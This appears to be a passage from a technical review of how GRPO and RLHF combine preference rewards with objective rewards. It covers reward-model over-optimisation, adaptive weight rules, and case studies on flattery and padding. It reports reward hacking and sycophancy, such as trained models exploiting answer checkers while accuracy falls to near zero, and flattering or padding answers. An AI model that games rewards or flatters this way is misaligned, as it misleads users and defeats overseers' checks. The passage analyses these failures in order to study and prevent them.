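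The log-sigmoid sum looks much like the plain sum here, but it limits how much a high preference score can make up for a wrong answer. A wrong answer can never score above −2.13, however high its preference score. A correct answer scores above that if its preference score is at least 0.04. Under the plain sum, the wrong answer C would overtake A if C's preference score reached 1.3.

The gate works here only because all the preference scores in this group lie between 0 and 1. Subtracting 1.5 from all four scores changes neither the choices that a Bradley-Terry model predicts nor the plain sum's advantages. But the gated rewards become −0.15 for A and 0.05 for B, while the wrong answers still get 0. The advantages are then −1.67 for A, +1.00 for B and +0.33 for each wrong answer, so training discourages a correct answer and reinforces both wrong ones. A designer therefore has to map a preference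 score to a range that starts at zero or above before gating it. Rescaling within the correct answers, as HERO does, achieves this for every prompt, but it also stretches a trivial difference between two correct answers across the whole range.

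## What happens when the preference score is optimised too far

A gate or a band of scores keeps a likeable wrong answer from scoring above a correct one. Among correct answers, however, the preference score still determines which ones training reinforces, and a long run keeps pushing that score up. The score only estimates what people like, and people don't always like the better answer, so past some point responses can get worse while the score keeps rising.

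### A correct, flattering and padded answer

Suppose a reward model has learned that people tend to choose friendly, thorough answers, so it gives extra points for compliments and extra paragraphs. The table shows four correct answers to one question, with invented scores. "Value" is what a careful reader would think each answer is worth.

| Response | Value | Preference score | Advantage | Advantage with a length reward |
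|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain | 1.0 | 1.0 | −1.37 | +0.23 |
| B: padded | 0.7 | 1.3 | −0.34 | −1.39 |
| C: flattering | 0.6 | 1.5 | +0.34 | +1.39 |
| D: flattering and padded | 0.3 | 1.8 | +1.37 | −0.23 |

All four answers pass the answer check, so the check does not affect the advantages, whatever its weight, and training reinforces the worst answer, D, most. Gating on correctness makes no difference either. In the last column, A and C gain one point for staying within a length limit. Training now discourages padding, but it reinforces the flattering answer C even more strongly than it reinforced D before, because an objective reward restrains the preference reward only in the qualities it measures, and neither of these rewards measures flattery.

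*TRACE* (2026) reports this pattern from preliminary GRPO runs on school mathematics. The main reward scored how well the model structured its reasoning as an argument, which is a measure of style but not of human preference. With this reward alone, the reasoning shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. A length reward fixed that, but the model then wrote well-structured reasoning that was factually irrelevant. Adding an accuracy reward reduced both problems.

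### Measuring the rise and fall

A preference reward can fail because the reward model mispredicts what people would choose, or because people choose a response that serves them badly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the first kind of failure. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

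The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For PPO, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence of the trained model from the starting model, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. By this formula, the gold score is back at its starting value at $e \approx 2.7$ times the distance $d$ at which it peaks. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that continued for 2.7 times as long as the best stopping point would therefore lose everything it had gained, if the formula held that far.

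Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality. If the error were normally distributed and independent of true quality, optimisation would select some responses because the reward model overrated them, but quality would still rise. If error and quality had equal variances, each extra point of score would add half a point of quality on average. The fall must have another cause, such as errors that grow as responses move away from those the reward model was trained on.

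Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced over-optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold scores at almost the same KL divergence from the initial policy, so the larger one did not over-optimise sooner. A KL penalty worked like early stopping. It slowed the policy's drift but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that the result for the KL penalty may depend on their training settings.

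*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The same formula fitted well with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse, which fits the example of the flattering answer.

The 2022 study found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They model the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the gain over the starting model is at most

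$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a divergence of about $\ln(pM)$, moving further from the starting model brings no further guaranteed benefit and risks over-optimisation.

Collecting more comparisons gives only weak protection, because the useful divergence grows with the logarithm of their number. Ten times as many comparisons raise it by only 2.3. If $p$ is 1, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit on the gain by about 10%. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the square-root-of-logarithm form explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n sampling and direct reweighting of responses, so the safe divergence under GRPO may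 differ. More data only improves the prediction of people's choices, so it doesn't help if people choose flattery.

### How the weight, the penalty and the length of training combine

By the formula for the best policy in standard RLHF, training multiplies the odds of a flattering response over a plain one by

$$\exp\left(\frac{w_P\,\Delta P + w_O\,\Delta O}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\Delta P$ and $\Delta O$ are the differences in preference score and objective reward. If both responses are correct, $\Delta O$ is zero and the exposure depends on $w_P/\beta$. If the flattering response is wrong, an answer check with a large weight suppresses it.

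This link does not hold in ordinary GRPO, because the preference weight cancels when every answer in a group is correct. Suppose that a starting model's answers are all correct, that 10% of them contain flattery, and that flattery adds one point to the preference score. The table shows how often the model would flatter if training continued until the model stopped changing, with $\beta = 0.04$ as in *DeepSeekMath*. The two GRPO columns assume large groups and use the conditions that Vojnovic and Yun derived.

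| Preference weight | Standard RLHF | Dr. GRPO | Ordinary GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 96% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 66% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 12% | 13% | 99.9% |

The weight has some effect under ordinary GRPO too when a group contains both right and wrong answers. Real runs stop well before this end state, so the number and size of the training steps often limit the damage more than the weight does. This is consistent with the delayed collapses that Li and colleagues saw at smaller weights.

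A short trial can also be misleading. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that standard RLHF makes a behaviour more common on a prompt exactly when the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ is higher for responses that show the behaviour than for those that don't. High scores dominate this average. Suppose plain responses all score 1, while 90% of flattering ones score 0 and 10% score 3, for a mean of only 0.3. With $w_P/\beta = 0.5$, the averages of $e^{R/\beta}$ are 1.65 for plain responses and 1.35 for flattering ones, so flattery becomes less common. With $w_P/\beta = 2$, they are 7.4 and 41, so flattery becomes more common.

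*PAIR* (2026) compares KL penalties in GRPO training of a multi-turn agent with a learned reward. Without a penalty, success on validation tasks peaked once and then declined. With $\beta = 0.01$, training produced several good checkpoints, typically near steps 100, 300 and 350. With $\beta$ at 0.1 or more, training was visibly slow. At learning rates of $10^{-6}$ or more, the reward reached its ceiling within 100 steps, so the final runs used a rate less than a third of $10^{-6}$. A light penalty seems to make a good stopping point easier to find, but finding it still requires a measure other than the reward.

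### Over-optimisation under GRPO

The closest test of a human-preference reward comes from image generation. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) used GRPO to train the image generator FLUX.1-dev, with rewards from HPSv2, a network trained on people's choices between images. The reward kept rising, but image quality began to collapse at around step 160, with severely oversaturated colours. The problem appeared later with UnifiedReward, a reward model whose scores varied more within a group.

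This difference fits the way GRPO magnifies small gaps between scores, including those that reflect only a quirk of the reward model. *Pref-GRPO* proposes comparing the images in a group pair by pair and rewarding each image for its share of wins. Prolonged training with this method did not drift towards degraded images.

A single inflated score can also change the advantages of the other responses. In the example of the four correct answers, if the reward model gave D a score of 5 instead of 1.8, the advantage of the flattering answer C would fall from +0.34 to −0.43, although C's own score hadn't changed. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) reduces this effect by assessing each response in two ways and giving less weight to scores that the second assessment doesn't support. On medical reasoning graded against a rubric, this reduced overclaiming and improved quality as rated by an independent judge.

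The damage is easier to measure in experiments on mathematics, because the answers can be checked. These experiments mostly use process reward models, which estimate whether each step of a solution is sound and don't measure human preference. In *VeriGate* (2026), GRPO quickly raised the score from such a model while correctness stayed nearly flat. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) found more extreme cases. With one reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With another, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

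*Reward Under Attack* also tested how much of such a gain came from style. Training raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing the solutions without changing their mathematics lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. A designer could test a preference reward in the same way, by removing compliments and padding from the responses and scoring them again.

An objective reward based on an answer check protects against an exploitable preference score only as long as the model can't exploit the check too. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the starting models already wrote many wrong answers that the checker accepted. After GRPO training on only 320 responses per run, the checker's acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern.

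Training meant to reduce flattery can go wrong in the same way. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) used GRPO with a multi-part reward to train a model to resist social pressure from users. In the first version, the reward rose briefly, then collapsed as the model drifted from its starting point and wrote ever shorter responses. Setting a minimum response length stabilised training.

### DeepSeek-R1's last 400 steps

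DeepSeek's main safeguard for R1 was to use preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because *DeepSeek-R1* says that more steps with them "may lead to reward hacking". R1 still made large gains, since most of its improvement on AlpacaEval during that stage probably came in those 400 steps.

The other safeguards were weak. Under the standard RLHF formula, a KL coefficient of 0.001 would let flattery spread to over 99.9% of answers in the earlier example, even at a preference weight of 0.01. In the first reinforcement-learning stage, DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty did not limit the total drift over a long run. The clipping parameter in that stage was 10, so a token's probability could rise elevenfold before clipping had any effect. *DeepSeek-R1* says the last stage kept most of these settings.

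DeepSeek also applied its helpfulness reward only to the final summary, to avoid interfering with the reasoning before it. This stops the reward model from scoring the style of the reasoning. But GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a summary that scores well still reinforces the reasoning before it, even if that reasoning was bad.

A fixed step count is a crude limit, because the safe number of steps depends on the reward model, the learning rate and the prompts. Some methods try to restrict optimisation only where the reward model is unreliable. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes GARDO, which penalises images whose reward scores are uncertain. It assumes that training tends to produce inflated scores on such images. GARDO also updates its reference model gradually and rewards varied outputs.

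### Clicks as a reward in online shopping

*Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied over-optimisation in a model that recommends products for the retailer JD.com. The reward came from a ranking model trained on clicks and purchases. Such a model is less reliable for products that users have rarely seen, because those products have had few chances to be clicked or bought.

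The comparison covered the model before reinforcement learning, GRPO alone, and GRPO mixed with supervised training at a fixed coefficient. Supervised training teaches the model to predict the user's actual next item, so the coefficient balances two training methods, not two rewards. AdaGRPO, the proposed method, always applies supervised training and adds GRPO only for selected examples. The table gives results at the end of training.

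| Training | Next item in the top 10 | Next item in the top 50 | Hallucinated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.01% | 24.44% | 0.08% |
| GRPO alone | 10.39% | 22.49% | 0.89% |
| Fixed mixture | 11.06% | 24.14% | 0.59% |
| AdaGRPO | 11.63% | 25.43% | 0.27% |

GRPO alone raised the click reward for the top ten items from 0.198 to 0.216, but retrieval got worse and hallucinations became eleven times as common. The fixed mixture raised the click reward further, to 0.239, and did less damage. It kept top-10 retrieval at its starting level, but top-50 retrieval slipped slightly and hallucinations were still rising at the end of training. The size of the reward gain is therefore a poor guide to how much harm training has done.

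AdaGRPO uses the reward only if two conditions hold. The policy must rank the user's actual next item outside its top third, and the ranking model must place that item in its top third, with five irrelevant items in the bottom tenth. Xu and colleagues support this rule with an analysis of 50 candidates per user. On average, the ranking model moved the actual next item up by only half a place over all examples, but by 23 places where both conditions held. The conditions inflate the second figure, because they select examples in which the ranking model places the item higher than the policy does.

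The size of AdaGRPO's advantage is also uncertain. Its lead over the fixed mixture is 0.57 percentage points in the top 10, but when Xu and colleagues divide the test set into five equal parts by difficulty, the lead is at most 0.17 points in any part. The two results can't both be right. In live tests, AdaGRPO raised product page views by 0.43%, while the fixed mixture's gain of 0.09% was not statistically significant. The tests ran in different weeks against different controls, so they don't compare the two methods directly.

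### When people reward the fault

The second kind of failure, in which people choose a response that serves them badly, depends on who is asked. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded how strongly responses agreed with the user in three sets of human comparisons. In all three, people preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one. The difference between the two shares of comparisons was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF (paid annotators), 8.6 in Chatbot Arena (votes from the public) and 1.5 in Community Alignment (annotators from five countries).

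Much of this preference for agreement is harmless because users are often right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The choice of annotators can therefore determine whether a preference model rewards this kind of flattery.

Judge models can add a similar bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against judges whose instructions either emphasised or suppressed a value such as empathy or social harmony. After 1,000 steps, training with the value emphasised produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than training with it suppressed. The researchers had chosen values for which judges already favoured sycophantic responses. Among randomly chosen values, emphasis increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. The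 experiment shows that a judge's instructions can increase sycophancy under GRPO, but not that they usually do.

Before OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the model did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. A trial that measures whether users like a model can't show that training has gone too far in making them like it. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it would change its training techniques and system prompts to steer the model away from flattery. Because the training algorithm is unknown, the case is not direct evidence about GRPO.

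Meta ran a similar experiment and published its reward weights, which OpenAI did not. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would give a response a heart (a "love reaction"). They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and the weight on predicted love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The optimiser repeatedly sampled four responses and trained on the best, with a KL penalty, so this was not GRPO either. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

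| Love weight | Change in love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The reward model correctly predicted that users would give more love reactions. These reactions are rare, at about one per 1,000 messages, so the 28% increase amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The responses became more cheerful but not longer, and reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

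The side effects came from training on love reactions, which users often give as a conversation ends. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Both versions trained on love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the one with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. The reward model for love reactions was also poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores.

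Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry score is arbitrary. The 0.25-point gap between the first and last versions is easier to interpret. If the scores are true log-odds, people would choose the response from the version without the love reward about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but modest loss.

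Each reward in this experiment had its own set of prompts, so the weights did not balance the rewards within a single response. On the love prompts, no helpfulness or safety score counted against an unnecessary goodbye. Han and colleagues found the lower weight of 0.1 a reasonable compromise. For future work, they suggest giving the love reward only when the helpfulness score is high, which should allow a farewell when the user is leaving and discourage it elsewhere.

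## Weights that are adjusted during training

Finding a good fixed weight usually takes several training runs, as in Han and colleagues' test of love reactions. Designers often find it easier to state a requirement, such as keeping at least 90% of answers correct, than to choose a weight that meets it. Several methods therefore use a rule to adjust the weights during training.

### A floor on objective quality

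Suppose a designer wants the highest average preference reward $P$ among models whose average objective reward $O$ is at least $f$. The usual method adds the condition to the objective with a *Lagrange multiplier* $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[P] + \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[O] - f)$$

Training changes the policy to raise $L$ and changes the multiplier to lower it. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $\mathbb{E}[O]-f$, so a downward step of size $\eta$, with the measured average $\bar O$, gives

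$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(f - \bar O)\big)$$

With a floor of 0.9, a measured average of 0.8 and a step size of 0.5, a multiplier of 1.00 rises to 1.05. If the average then reaches 0.95, the multiplier falls to 1.025.

The term $\lambda f$ is the same for every response, so the policy trains on $P + \lambda O$, a weighted sum with a preference weight of 1 and an objective weight of $\lambda$. The floor $f$ determines $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ settles above zero, the average objective reward equals the floor, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the average preference reward falls as the floor rises. At $\lambda = 2$, raising the floor by 0.01 would lower the average preference reward by about 0.02 points.

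A run with $\lambda$ fixed at its final value would usually have the same best policy, so the main benefit of adjusting $\lambda$ is finding the weight in one run instead of a sweep. Ties are an exception. No fixed weight singles out an even mixture of responses A and B from the discussion of Pareto fronts. With a floor of 0.5 on quality, a moving multiplier pushes the policy back towards that mixture whenever the policy produces A too often, although it may oscillate around the mixture.

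A floor on quality does not reward quality above it. If accuracy is 95% and the floor is 90%, the multiplier on the quality reward falls, and training may lower accuracy by five points for a small gain in preference reward. The floor also applies to the average over all questions, so the model can meet it by answering easy questions perfectly and hard ones badly.

Two 2023 papers apply constraints to RLHF. Dai and colleagues' *Safe RLHF* maximises a reward subject to limits on safety costs. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz and colleagues set thresholds for the individual parts of a composite reward and adjust the multipliers to reduce over-optimisation.

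Setting a penalty by hand can be difficult. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) tried fixed penalties from 100 to 1,000 on a control task with a required final state. The smallest penalty was too weak for the policy to learn to reach that state, and the largest destabilised training, though the sweep used only one random seed.

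An adjusted multiplier can also become too large, because it keeps growing as long as the model misses the floor. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that this leads to very large policy updates, and proposes a softmax that makes the weights of the main reward and all constraints add to 1. Ordinary GRPO already limits the updates by dividing by the standard deviation of the total reward. But the preference reward still has almost no influence with a very large multiplier in any group where the objective reward varies.

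### How normalisation changes the multiplier

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combine this method with GRPO. Their constraints are 0/1 tests of whether a response breaks a rule, so each threshold is a maximum rate of violations. They show that if GRPO adds up the rewards before normalising, constraint $k$ has an effective multiplier of

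$$\tilde\lambda_k = \lambda_k\,\frac{s_k}{s_{\text{total}}}$$

on its standardised score. A rule that 10% of responses break has a standard deviation of 0.30, and one that 1% break has a standard deviation of 0.10. The effective multiplier therefore shrinks as the model learns the rule, even if $\lambda_k$ stays the same.

The multipliers also affect each other through $s_{\text{total}}$. Suppose the main reward has a standard deviation of 1 and is uncorrelated with these two constraints. If all three weights start at 1 and the first constraint's multiplier rises to 5, the second constraint's effective multiplier falls from 0.10 to 0.06. The main reward's effective multiplier falls in the same proportion, from 0.95 to 0.55, so the balance between the main reward and the second constraint does not change within the group.

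To remove the shared denominator, Girgis and colleagues normalise each reward and constraint before applying the multipliers. They acknowledge that this does not preserve the original objective exactly. Within a group, the raw weighted sum keeps the Lagrangian's weight $\lambda_k$, whereas normalising first replaces it with $\lambda_k/s_k$. Dr. GRPO would preserve the objective, because it does not divide by a standard deviation.

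Their largest experiment trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan a car's route. The main reward combined progress and comfort. Three constraints required the car to avoid collisions, stay within the drivable area and follow the driving direction, each in 99% of cases. The table shows results on difficult test scenes. Overall scores run from 0 to 1, and a serious violation sets a scene's score to 0.

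| Training | On drivable area | Progress | Overall, real scenes | Overall, synthetic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| Equal fixed weights, normalised first | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 | 0.370 |
| Hand-tuned fixed weights, normalised first | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constraints, summed first | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constraints, normalised first | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |

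Training with constraints clearly worked better than training with either set of fixed weights, both of which made driving worse than before training. But only two of the many possible sets of fixed weights were tested. The best constrained model stayed on the drivable area in only 92.8% of real test scenes, so a 99% target in training does not guarantee 99% on harder cases.

When the rewards were summed first, the drivable-area constraint's weight rose nearly to its maximum and the main reward's weight fell almost to zero, yet progress kept rising and the constraint stayed below its target. This could be because GRPO cancels the main reward's weight in groups where every route stays on the road, since only the main reward varies in those groups.

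Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers to school mathematics problems and set minimum levels for correctness and format. Their 7-billion-parameter model solved 88.7% of problems, compared with 76.8% for GDPO, but its answers averaged 257 tokens and GDPO's averaged 127. GDPO with a larger weight on correctness might also have solved more problems with longer answers. None of these experiments used a human-preference reward.

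### An example with real clicks

*What to Edit Next* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does include one. Users of Alibaba's Qwen app create an image in conversation, and an 8-billion-parameter model suggests further edits. The model writes about six suggestions, and the app displays three of them at random. The first version of the model's GRPO training used five rewards.

| Reward | What it measures | Weight |
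|---|---|---|
| Click preference | Average score from a model trained on users' clicks | 1.0, fixed |
| Validity | Whether the list has the right format and five to seven suggestions | 1.0, fixed |
| Familiarity | Average log-probability under the model before reinforcement learning | 0.3, fixed |
| Length | 1 for a short suggestion, falling to 0 for a long one | Starts at 0.5 |
| Diversity | 1 minus the similarity of the two most alike suggestions | Starts at 0.5 |

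The click model learned from 164,401 pairs, each containing a suggestion that a user clicked and one displayed above it that the user did not click. It learned to score suggestions higher when they were padded with superfluous words, and did so for all ten suggestions in a test. Training on preference alone lengthened the average suggestion from 11.9 to 17.0 characters.

Zhang and colleagues calculate the advantages as GDPO does, in groups of eight lists. After each batch they update a running average $\tilde m_k$ of the length or diversity measure, then the weight:

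$$\tilde m_k \leftarrow 0.9\,\tilde m_k + 0.1\,m_k, \qquad \lambda_k \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}(\lambda_k + 0.1\,\delta_k,\ 0,\ 1)$$

Here $m_k$ is the measurement from the current batch, and $\delta_k$ is the amount by which the running average misses its target. The average length score should be at least 0.80, and at most 5% of lists should have a diversity score below 0.2. If 25% of lists are that repetitive, $\delta_k$ is 0.20 and the diversity weight rises from 0.50 to 0.52. It would reach its cap of 1 after 25 such batches. If the length score averages 0.90, the length weight falls by 0.01 per batch.

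This is the multiplier update with smoothing and a cap. Smoothing keeps one unusual batch from moving the weight much. The cap keeps the model from making its suggestions differ by adding unrelated objects, but with it, training may never reach the target.

Eight experts rated 800 suggestions from each version on a scale from 0 to 3, without knowing which version produced them. The expert score in the table is each version's total rating minus the total for a model that relied on prompting alone. The last column counts suggested edits that need something missing from the image or would produce what is already there.

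| Training | Expert score | Repetition | Edits that don't fit the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | +332 | 17.2% | 3.0% |
| Click, validity, familiarity and length rewards | +374 | 28.1% | 4.4% |
| Diversity reward added | +383 | 19.1% | 4.0% |
| Per-reward normalisation and adjusted weights added | +405 | 11.9% | 3.7% |
| Image check added | +446 | 8.8% | 0.9% |

Normalisation and adjusted weights together added 22 points, or about 0.03 points per suggestion. In a separate test, adjusting the weights alone cut repetition from 20.8% to 9.6%. The natural control, a higher fixed weight on diversity, is missing. If the weight rose to its cap and stayed there, a fixed weight of 1 would have worked about as well.

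A two-week trial with millions of users per version measured the click rate and how often users kept edited images. Compared with the prompted model, the version with five rewards raised the click rate by 33.5%, and the version before reinforcement learning raised it by 25.3%. The rate at which users kept edited images rose by 7.5% with the five-reward version, less than the 13.7% gain with the earlier version. The weights could adjust only for length and diversity, and neither measured whether a suggested edit made sense for the image.

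Zhang and colleagues solved this by adding an image check as a sixth reward, with a fixed weight of 0.5. The gain in kept images rose to 16.3%, and the click rate stayed almost the same, at 32.7% above the prompted model. In this system, adding a reward for the unmeasured quality helped more than adjusting the weights of the other rewards.

### Rewarding progress on several scores at once

Other methods do without a target. Lu and colleagues, who motivate changing weights with the argument about non-convex fronts, propose two. The first uses *hypervolume*, the size of the region of outcomes that are no better on any score than some model found so far. With two scores and one earlier model at (0.8, 0.5), the region is a rectangle with an area of 0.40. A new model at (0.7, 0.7) enlarges it by 0.14. After each training step, the method measures this gain $\Delta H$ on validation problems and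 multiplies all rewards in the next step by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta H)$$

Here the factor would be 0.71, compared with 0.5 for a step that brings no progress.

The factor is the same for every reward and every response, so it does not change the balance between rewards. Ordinary GRPO also cancels the factor when it divides by the standard deviation. Yet in one comparison under GRPO, with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, accuracy rose from 0.832 to 0.850 and answers shortened from 701 to 619 tokens. Unless the implementation skips the division, these differences must come from chance. The method requires a validation run after every step, and across three algorithms it barely reduced the number of training steps.

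The second method does change the weights. With $g_i$ as the gradient of the average of reward $i$, meaning the change in the model's parameters that would raise it fastest, the rule is

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\,e^{c I_i}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{c I_k}}, \qquad I_i = g_i\cdot\sum_k g_k$$

where $c$ sets the speed. A reward gains weight relative to the others if its gradient is large or points the same way as theirs. For gradients of (2, 0) and (−1, 1), the sum is (1, 1), so $I_1 = 2$ and $I_2 = 0$. With $c = 0.1$, equal weights become 0.55 and 0.45.

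Lu and colleagues used 0/1 rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. The weight on brevity soon fell to about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept growing. The table compares the results with those from fixed weights under GRPO. Each row shows the average over the checkpoints on a run's Pareto front.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based weights | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |
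| Best fixed weights for accuracy, same settings | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed weights favouring brevity and clarity, settings of the hypervolume experiment | 0.837 | 650 | 0.970 |

The gradient rule shortened answers by 22% compared with fixed weights under the same settings, without losing accuracy. But the last row shows that fixed weights did nearly as well in the hypervolume experiment, which used a constant learning rate. The gradient experiment used a decaying rate and effectively switched clipping off. With REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, equal fixed weights in the hypervolume experiment reached an accuracy of 0.798 with 872 tokens, while the gradient rule reached 0.802 with 1,202. The gradient rule's advantage may therefore be due in large part to settings that suited fixed weights badly.

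The rule needs a separate gradient for each reward, and Lu and colleagues reduced the computation this takes by using only the model's middle layers. The rule reached its Pareto front in about six fewer steps than fixed weights, out of roughly 70 steps. They report only limited gains on two other models, for which shorter answers meant lower accuracy. This is a serious limitation because a designer needs help with weights mainly when the rewards conflict.

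A preference model would create further problems. Tripling its scores triples its gradient, so the preference reward would gain weight because of its units, unless the designer standardised the scores first. Noise would also increase its weight, because random error makes a gradient estimated from one batch longer on average, and $I_i$ includes the square of that length.

### Weights based on spread within the group

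Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, propose a cheaper rule that gives more weight to rewards with more spread in the current group. Their method standardises each reward, then replaces the written weight $w_k$ with

$$\tilde w_k = \frac{w_k s_k}{\sum_l w_l s_l}$$

Multiplying a standardised score by $s_k$ undoes the division by $s_k$, so the result is

$$A_i^{\text{DVAO}} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sum_l w_l s_l} = A_i^{\text{GRPO}}\,\frac{s_{\text{total}}}{\sum_l w_l s_l}$$

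DVAO's advantages are therefore those of the plain weighted sum, multiplied by a factor of at most 1. For the four answers with preference scores of 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3, the factor is 0.61, and the advantages become +0.26, +0.78, −0.13 and −0.90. Every reward has the same actual influence as in ordinary GRPO, so a reward with a wide spread still dominates the group's advantages.

DVAO changes how much each group counts. For two rewards with equal weighted spreads and a correlation of $r$, it scales the group's contribution by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$. This factor is 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 0.22 at a correlation of −0.9, so DVAO learns less from groups in which the rewards conflict. If only one reward varies, the factor is 1 and that reward's weight cancels as before.

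Jiang and colleagues tested the method with a correctness reward and a 0/1 reward for length or format. The table lists average accuracy, then the share of responses that met the length or format rule.

| Task and model | Weighted sum | Per-reward normalisation | GDPO | DVAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | 39.0%, 96.4% | 38.8%, 96.2% | 13.4%, 97.8% | 42.2%, 99.9% |
| Mathematics, 8B | 46.3%, 98.7% | 45.4%, 98.8% | 14.7%, 100.0% | 47.5%, 99.9% |
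| Tool use, 3B | 51.0%, 60.5% | 53.5%, 64.7% | 52.7%, 65.9% | 56.7%, 76.7% |
| Tool use, 7B | 58.4%, 76.4% | 44.3%, 68.0% | 60.1%, 68.1% | 63.0%, 79.2% |

DVAO was 1 to 6 points more accurate than the plain weighted sum and needed almost no extra compute. It also did better in a sweep of five weight settings, so its advantage does not depend on equal weights.

The baseline results are questionable, however. GDPO differs from per-reward normalisation only by dividing all the advantages in a batch by the same number, yet its accuracy on mathematics was about a third as high. This gap is hard to explain because Jiang and colleagues trained with AdamW, an optimiser that largely cancels steady changes in the size of the gradient. Either the results vary a lot between runs or something went wrong in the GDPO runs.

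Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO*, also use spread, but their method, TaRoS, does change the balance between rewards. It puts the rewards in a fixed order and calculates a utility for each one in the current group:

$$g_j = h(\bar r_j - \tau_j) + \beta\,(S_j - S_{j+1})$$

A softmax turns the utilities into weights. The function $h$ rises with the group's average score $\bar r_j$ relative to a threshold $\tau_j$. The separation index $S_j$ is 0 when all responses score the same and 1 when only one scores above zero. A reward therefore gains weight when the group scores well on it and when it separates the responses better than the next reward in the order. The $h$ term has the opposite effect to a constraint, which adds weight when the model scores badly.

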